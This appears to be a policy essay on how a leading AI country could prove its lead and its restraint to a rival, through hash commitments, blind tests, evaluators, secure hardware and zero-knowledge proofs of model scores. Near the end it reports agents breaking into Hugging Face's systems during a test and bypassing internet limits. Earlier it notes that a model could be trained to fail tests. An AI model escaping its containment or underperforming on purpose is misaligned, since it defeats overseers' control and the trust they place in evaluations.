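In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the jumbled letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he rearranged them into a Latin sentence that means "as the extension, so the force". The anagram kept the law secret but let him prove later that he had known it in 1676. The cryptographic hashes that Anthropic published in April for its unrepaired flaws serve the same purpose more securely.

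Publishing a hash of a result lets a company prove later that it had the result by that date. Suppose an American company proves a theorem in January and publishes only the hash of the proof. In July a Chinese model proves the same theorem, and the company releases its own proof. Chinese mathematicians recalculate the hash, check the proof in Lean, and learn that the Americans were at least six months ahead on that problem. A hash can therefore date the work of unreleased models, which Epoch AI's comparisons leave out.

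The company has to add a string of random characters to the document before hashing it. Otherwise, if the contents are short and predictable, a rival can hash all the likely versions and look for a match. The rival also has to save its own copy of the hash in January, so that the company can't substitute a different one later.

A bluffer can publish hashes of many guesses and later reveal only the correct one. For example, someone who publishes one hash of "the experiment will succeed" and another of "the experiment will fail" can later claim to have known the result. This trick works for forecasts and yes-or-no claims, but not for proofs, because every hashed proof would have to be correct. The leader can prevent this suspicion by promising to reveal the text behind every hash on a fixed date.

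The main weakness is that the evidence arrives late. A hash published during negotiations provides almost no evidence until the leader reveals what was hashed, though a government that has done this on schedule for twenty earlier hashes is more credible when it publishes the next. Publishing a hash can also alert the rival that there is something to look for.

### Problems that the rival chooses

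A rival that distrusts the leader's choice of problems can set its own. Leading mathematicians did something similar in February 2026 when they published First Proof, ten research problems whose solutions they already had. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten and warns that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A government would do better to use problems whose answers a computer can check.

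Suppose Chinese experts write 20 new problems and test them on the best Chinese system, which solves 30%. They send the problems to the American developer, which returns 18 correct answers. If the American system were no better, it would solve each problem with probability 0.3, and the chance of getting 18 or more right would be

190 × 0.3¹⁸ × 0.7² + 20 × 0.3¹⁹ × 0.7 + 0.3²⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

or about 4 in 100 million. Here 190 is the number of ways to choose which two problems the system fails. Luck is therefore out of the question. The problems are also new, so the developer can't have trained on them, which removes one of the main sources of benchmark error. The American system's true success rate on problems like these is probably somewhere between 68% and 99%.

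The calculation rules out luck, but the developer may have scored well for reasons other than a better model, such as making many attempts at each problem. An American system exactly as good as the Chinese one could make seven tries at each problem and use a computer to pick out the correct answers. If the tries are independent, it would solve each problem with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%, and get at least 18 of 20 more than three-quarters of the time. Real models tend to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the developer would need more than seven tries, but a company with enough chips could run hundreds at once. In that case, the rival would learn only that the leader has more computing power, which it probably already knew.

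The developer could also have people solve the problems. If each problem takes a specialist 40 hours, 20 problems take 800 hours, which a hundred specialists could finish in an eight-hour day. The rival's best defence is to set more problems with a shorter deadline. Solving 500 such problems in an hour would take 20,000 specialists, even if they could divide the work perfectly, and nobody could secretly assemble that many. A large set of moderately hard problems is therefore better evidence than a few extremely hard ones.

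Partial human help is harder to exclude. In September OpenAI said its model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. According to Information Age, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent some $15 million on computing. OpenAI denies it, and nobody can settle the dispute by reading the proof.

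The rival also can't see what each answer cost. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to solve the August problems would cost roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took that to be the cost per problem. The two readings differ by a factor of ten, and neither includes the cost of problems the model failed to solve. The cost matters to a rival because a state can use an ability every day at $200 a time, but would have to ration one that costs $15 million.

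A blind challenge reveals little of the leader's model, since twenty answers are not much to train another model on. The rival may give away more. The problems it sets hint at what it considers important, and the 30% figure, if it became public, is the kind of fact about its own programme that Stalin concealed in 1946. The rival will probably choose neutral subjects and keep its own score secret, in which case the test will reveal little about the military abilities it fears most.

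### Evaluators whom both sides might believe

A blind challenge does not show how many attempts a result took, how much it cost or whether people helped, but an outside evaluator with enough access can find out. The leader gives the evaluator access, and the rival gets the evaluator's report.

The rival then has to decide whether to trust the evaluator. The AI Security Institute belongs to a close American ally, and CAISI openly works to advance American leadership. A Chinese official could suspect either body of exaggerating a model's capabilities when Washington wants to intimidate Beijing, and of understating them when Washington wants to reassure Beijing.

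In September 2026 Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged the same. These evaluators could examine models months before release, which would fill the largest gap in the public measurements. The pledges respond mainly to American worries about whether the companies are careful enough. They offer little proof to a foreign government, since American companies are likely to choose people from the United States or its allies and to limit what the evaluators may publish.

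Beijing would be most convinced by experts it chose itself, but an American company would treat them as likely spies. A compromise might use a neutral country's institute, or a mixed team that can question the model in a supervised room but can't take anything out.

Washington would expect any joint testing to go both ways, and some Chinese experts fear that it would be used to spy on Chinese companies. Geopolitechs adds that the fear extends to sensitive industrial and government data, and that "white-box" inspection, which opens up a model's weights, code and training data, would probably cross a red line. Promises that rest only on "black-box" testing, which shows the tester only a model's answers, look hard to verify or enforce. Some American experts have suggested cooperating on test methods and standards instead, without sharing core models. That would avoid the spying problem, but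 each government would still have to trust the other's results.

### Secure hardware

A computer might replace the trusted evaluator. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor hashes the software there and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and confirm which program produced a result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety benchmarks, so an auditor can verify a model's results without seeing the model.

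The method is fast because the model runs almost normally. AI companies have other reasons to want such hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces research on using it to protect the company's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and its users' data.

A rival would have to trust whoever makes the chips. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the method moves trust to the chip vendor's keys, its built-in software and its resistance to physical snooping. The main vendors are American, and a Chinese official would assume that Washington could obtain the keys. The leader also has the machine in its own building, where it could tamper with the hardware. In 2024 researchers published BadRAM, an attack that defeated one American vendor's protection with about $10 of equipment by making a memory module report a false size.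 The vendor issued a fix, but a government could spend far more on an attack. If China supplied the processors instead, the American developer would have to load its best model onto Chinese hardware.

### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Arms-control researchers have worked on a closely related problem. An inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real nuclear warhead, but its owner wants to keep the design secret. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature* based on zero-knowledge proofs, which are procedures that convince someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

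The inspector and the owner send neutrons through the object into a bank of detectors. Some parts let through fewer neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring it to a fixed total, say 1,000. The owner loads 800 where a real warhead lets through 200 neutrons, and 300 where it lets through 700. With a real warhead, every detector ends up near 1,000, and the inspector learns only that the object matches. A fake lets through different numbers, so the totals differ from 1,000 in a visible pattern.

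The owner might load the detectors so that a fake would pass. The inspector therefore also tests a reference warhead, perhaps one chosen at random from a missile on duty. The owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides which set to use on which object. If the sets differ, the owner has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping detection, which falls to 1 in 32 after five rounds. A team that included Glaser and Goldston later tried a version of the method on metal cubes.

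A leader in AI could use the same two ideas by first committing to something secret and then letting the rival make an unpredictable choice.

### Proving a test score

The leader first publishes a hash-like fingerprint of its model's weights. The rival then sends its questions, and the leader runs the model on them and computes a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the answers. The rival checks the proof on its own computer. Because the fingerprint came first, the leader can't train the model on the questions. People can't answer for the model either, because the proof would fail. The leader would also have to commit to the model's instructions in advance, or specialists could add hints to them.

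South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed using such proofs as certificates of a model's performance on a set of tests. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, built a version in which the developer commits to the weights and an auditor then picks the texts to test the model on. The proof shows how well the model does on those texts without revealing the weights or the training data.

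The obstacle has been cost. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that the developer has to redo the model's arithmetic in a form suited to cryptography and account for every intermediate value. In 2025 *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, and called the approach impractical. (Parameters are another name for weights.) Results from 2026 are much better:

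| System | Model | Reported cost of proving | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 7 billion | About 2,646 seconds per token | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, covering only some operations | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
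| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

These figures come from different hardware and security settings, so the comparison is rough. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved one request for 6.4 cents on a single graphics processor, and one processor core can check the proof in under a minute. But his system isn't zero-knowledge, so if a company used it on a secret model, about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights.

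FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November, hides the weights and handles a much larger model, though that model uses only about 16 billion of its 401 billion parameters for each token. By default each proof checks one token of output, and an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. Song puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs just to read the same text. Developers of the leading models don't publish their sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much the method must scale up to handle them.

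Both systems prove a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time. Song considers this a fundamental flaw, because customers want proof of the service they are paying for. The mismatch matters less to a rival government, because if the simplified model passes a difficult test, the developer has at least that much ability. Any loss of accuracy makes the leader look weaker than it is.

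Long tasks are a bigger problem. The British institute allowed Mythos 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network. At Solberg's rate, proving that much text would take about 24,000 proofs, some 26 days on one processor and around $1,600, before the extra cost of a long memory. A government could afford that, but his system could not produce that many proofs without revealing the weights. The proofs would also cover only what the model wrote, and the leader would be running the network it attacked. To be sure the attack had worked, the rival would have to run the network itself, and it could then record every technique the model used.

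A rival must also trust the software that checks the proofs. The mathematics behind FlashProve has a machine-checked proof in Lean, but its programs have only had ordinary testing. Beijing would not have to rely on American cryptographers to examine the programs, because Chinese researchers such as Liang at Peking University and Xia and his colleagues at Shenzhen University could do it.

### What a proven ability leaves open

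Each of these methods proves only a minimum level of capability. A developer that answers 18 of 20 problems has a system at least good enough to do that, but may have kept a better one out of the test. Warhead inspectors can similarly confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how many others are stored elsewhere.

No test of a single model can prove an upper limit on what the leader can do. The leader could offer an old model, or train one to fail on certain subjects, and a zero-knowledge proof would still confirm the poor score. Even an honest test might use worse prompts and tools than an army would. This matters most when the leader wants to reassure its rival. To calm Chinese fears about missile launchers, the United States would have to account for every model and sensor it has.

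The methods prove even less about how long the lead will last. A blind challenge measures the gap only on the day of the test. A series of sealed results, opened over several years, could show that the gap was six months one year and four the next, which is the best record of a trend these methods could provide. But how soon the gap closes depends partly on the rival's unpublished work, which the rival knows more about than the leader does.

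## Signals that cost the leader something

A rival can check a proof in Lean or a cryptographic certificate of a test score, but neither is evidence of what the model's owner intends to do. Governments judge one another's intentions mainly by actions, and they give more weight to actions that require a sacrifice. A sacrifice is evidence of intent only if a bluffing government would have been unwilling to make it.

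### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) described two ways a government can make its stated intentions credible. It can sink costs by paying something now that it can't recover. Or it can tie its hands by creating a penalty it will suffer only if it backs down, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. He acknowledged that the logic doesn't hold in every real case.

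Many real acts both sink costs and tie hands, as the political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues military moves do. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) adds two more kinds of signal by asking when a government bears the cost and whether its later behaviour changes that cost. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies all four kinds to AI.

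| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does the bill depend on what it does later? | CSET's example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | Public commitments to test models |
| Instalment | Later | No | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible | Now, with a possible refund | Yes | Investment in models that people can interpret |

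Quek also ran experiments on how credible people found each kind of signal. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low.

A leader in AI has to convey that it is ahead and that it will not abuse its lead. Either message could be a bluff. A country whose models are no better than its rival's could claim to be ahead, and a country that is ahead could promise restraint while planning to dominate its rival as soon as it can.

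### Signals of being ahead

Spending on data centres is the most visible cost. In the autumn of 2025, CSET noted that OpenAI had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power while earning about $13 billion a year. A country that was behind might spend just as heavily to catch up. After Sputnik, when Americans thought they were losing, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Data centres therefore show that a country is rich and determined, but not that its models are ahead. A company can also cancel a commitment, so the cost is not sunk until it has paid the builders.

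Withholding a profitable model looks more convincing, because developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors match it. But the size of the sacrifice depends on how good the model is, which is what the rival is trying to find out. A developer with a mediocre model could call it too dangerous to sell and lose almost nothing. Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview was more credible because the partners in Project Glasswing were using the model and could have contradicted the company.

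Withdrawing a model already on sale is a better signal, because customers have tried it and outsiders know its price. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for only about three days when Anthropic disabled it after the Commerce Department's order in June, according to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026). A worry that users could bypass the model's safeguards and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, apparently prompted the order. The officials had no shares to sell and were hurting an American company, but they might have acted from caution or because of their quarrel with Anthropic. The same episode quotes a complaint that loopholes still let the chips used to make such models reach China.

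A third option is to share defensive benefits early. Revealing one software flaw proves little, but a country with weaker models would struggle to match Washington if it sent Beijing fixes for 500 serious flaws in software that Chinese banks and hospitals use, before anyone else had the fixes. The United States would also be giving up flaws that its own hackers could have used against China, so the gift would be modest evidence of restraint as well as strength, though Beijing would suspect that Washington had kept the most useful flaws for itself.

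A leader can also back its claim to be ahead by announcing in advance that its model will take a test set by the rival, and accepting the embarrassment if the model fails. A country that was not ahead would avoid such an announcement.

### Khrushchev's missiles

Khrushchev kept boasting about missiles after 1957, and he gave up nothing at the time by doing so. In February 1959 he said publicly that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He could point to Sputnik and to the first successful test of such a missile, which the Soviet Union had announced in August 1957. But the missile was clumsy and needed enormous launch facilities, and *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird for the CIA, reports that the Soviet Union deployed it at only one operational site. Khrushchev's son later said that the boasts were meant to prevent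 an American attack, according to dwkcommentaries' *Conflicting Opinions Regarding the Relative Strength of U.S. and Soviet Missiles, 1960-1962*.

Many Americans believed Khrushchev. In June 1959 a CIA paper accepted his claim of mass production as fact. In 1960 the US Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a larger threat, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, had already warned that the most dangerous years of the "missile-lag period" would be 1960 to 1964, and he made the issue part of his presidential campaign.

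American intelligence disproved the claim, but Bird and Bird point out that this meant showing there was no large force anywhere in the Soviet Union, which required pictures of almost every place where one could be. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. In 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By that September, American analysts put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, according to the estimate published in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

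Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that the new administration had concluded by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was in America's favour. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters so. The administration's deliberate reply to Moscow came on 21 October, in a speech Gilpatric gave in Hot Springs, Virginia. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he says the speech was meant to show Moscow that the United States would stand firm over Berlin and to win allied support for a new defence strategy. According to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy edited it line by line.

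Gilpatric said that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, American officials also gave NATO allies briefings with pictures, expecting Soviet intelligence to hear of them. Two days after Gilpatric's speech, the Soviet defence minister answered it at a Communist Party congress in Moscow, where officials had moved his speech forward.

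Khrushchev had good reason to believe Gilpatric's speech, because he knew how few missiles the Soviets had and Gilpatric was telling him that the Americans knew too. Even a statement that is easy to make can be credible when the listener can check it against his own secrets. This would be harder to repeat with AI. Satellites can photograph data centres but not models, and an American official who accurately described China's best unreleased model would give away a spy. The speech did not calm the rivalry either. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he was partly trying to make up for the shortage the Americans had exposed.

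### Why rivals discount what AI companies claim

AI companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate their lead to investors and customers, and often to exaggerate to Washington how close China is to overtaking them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the second kind of exaggeration. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win "the AI War". He had earlier told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Aschenbrenner's fund, which Transformer puts at more than $1.5 billion, invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, which would all gain from the race he describes.

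The claims may still be true, and Transformer allows that some of the people making them believe them. But a Chinese official who hears a company tell shareholders that it leads the world and tell Congress that it is losing can reasonably ignore both. Even caution can be good for sales. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuses Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Some of the Chinese commentators who read the Mythos announcement as a pricing strategy made much the same point.

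### Why paying in advance does not prove restraint

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI let it do so easily. They doubt any country will gain such an advantage, but think fear of it could be enough to provoke a preventive attack.

A simplified version of their model shows why sunk costs fail. Suppose the rival will attack unless reassured, and a war would cost each side 3. An aggressive American government would gain 10 by using its advantage against the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would pay up to 3 in advance to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 13, because it would avoid a loss of 3 and gain 10 later. An aggressive government would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing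 from the payment. The same is true of instalment costs.

With tied hands, the United States would face a penalty for breaking its promise. If the penalty were 10 or more, neither kind of government would gain by breaking the promise, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind it faced. A penalty that large would be hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments would have little power to punish a state that had outgrown them all.

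Governments also change. If the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive government, the rival has to estimate the probability p that a restrained one will turn aggressive. In the model, it refrains from attacking only if

p ≤ c ÷ V

where c is what a war would cost the rival and V is what it would lose if the United States abused its advantage. With c at 3 and V at 30, the rival can tolerate at most a 10% chance. Few people would put the chance that a future president will be more aggressive that low.

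That calculation assumes the rival is sure the United States will get a decisive advantage. If the rival instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States will gain it if so, the danger is a quarter as large, and the rival can tolerate a 40% chance of a change for the worse. This is why Patell and Guest find restraint hardest to demonstrate when one state is certain to win. They also think that a rival that expects to catch up needs the promise to last only until then. Realistic doubts make restraint much easier to demonstrate, in their view, but proof of the lead removes those doubts.

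### Commitments that might bind

Patell and Guest look to reducible costs for larger penalties. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Unlike money on deposit, the chips could stay there indefinitely because the United States could keep using them. But a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. No one knows how many chips would make the penalty large enough, since losing chips that seem valuable now could be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer.

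The leader could also limit what its weapons can do, as in Drexler's proposal for defences that are useless for attack. A missile could disable itself on entering a rival's airspace. The rival would have to verify this lock and be sure that the United States had no other weapons without one. Patell and Guest also suggest punishments that take effect automatically, such as cutting power to military data centres after an American first strike. They cite the Iran nuclear agreement of 2015, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. That rule applied to a much weaker country, and they think it very unlikely that the United States would accept a similar rule today.

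Their more ordinary proposals would help less but are easier to start. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave, though a later government could remove it. Congress could require the president to consult it before using force. The wording would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected by the president to last, more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Some signals could also frighten the rival. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons would suggest that such weapons were coming.

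In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay written before the 2024 presidential election, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers and governments will cut corners on safety if they can't tell whether others are doing so. He wants outsiders to have high confidence that a developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident, that its statements are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning deliberate harm. He also wants them to see signs of any change of plan early enough to respond. He thought no testing before a model's release had come close to this standard.

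Brundage puts tracking of computing power near the top of his list, because proving that one project is safe would mean little if its owner could be running another in secret. He also proposes paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who report hidden data centres or companies that show auditors the wrong model. This would be a good example of tied hands, since an honest government would lose little by offering rewards to its own engineers, but a cheating one would be paying them to expose it. Brundage would test the methods on companies first, following the example of an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists worked together to see whether they could detect underground nuclear explosions. Much later, armed forces might examine each other's AI systems.

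Brundage concedes that they might not want to, because looking dangerous can deter an enemy and binding themselves means giving up options. CSET notes that American statements about democratic AI signal a commitment to certain values, but can also alienate partners who don't share them and invite charges of hypocrisy.

### The pauses of 2026

In an early case described in CSET's report, Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released a similarly capable one. CSET read this as a costly signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid a rush. The pauses of 2026 were larger and had more obvious causes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic wrote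 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

These pauses are moderately good evidence that the companies thought their models were dangerous, since a company is unlikely to advertise a product by admitting that it lost control of it. They are weak evidence of a lead over China, because an agent can also escape when the barriers around it are poor. They are almost no evidence of how the United States would treat a rival, because the companies stopped to fix their own safeguards and decided for themselves when to start again. Outsiders couldn't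 check that they had stopped. Beijing might even have found the news alarming, as a sign that American companies couldn't control what they were building.

Amodei's call in September to pace frontier AI development committed Anthropic to little beyond admitting outside evaluators. A slowdown would suit a company near the front if it preserved the ranking. Chinese readers also know his record. Transformer notes that Amodei has called for tighter controls on chip exports and that his version of the entente strategy offers authoritarian countries a share of AI's benefits if they convert to liberal democracy, and confronts them with superior military force if they don't. As competition grew, Anthropic had also loosened an earlier pledge that was meant to bind it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no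 longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Trump then contradicted the message. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. He gave up nothing by making these remarks, but they were easy to believe because they matched his policy. They may also have made it slightly harder for him to agree to slow down, since he would now look weak if he did.

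CSET had warned that companies and governments could send conflicting signals, which officials abroad might misread. The American government has also contradicted itself. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes the government's reversals over Mythos to competing worries, including anxiety about Chinese access, uncertainty about what the technology can do, and distrust of the companies that make it.

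Beijing will probably not give conflicting signals equal weight. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. On that view, a company's stronger model adds to what Washington could use. The company's restraint matters much less, because Washington could overrule it, and the order against Anthropic in June showed how quickly the government can act. So an American company can increase Beijing's fear on its own but would need its government's help to reduce it.
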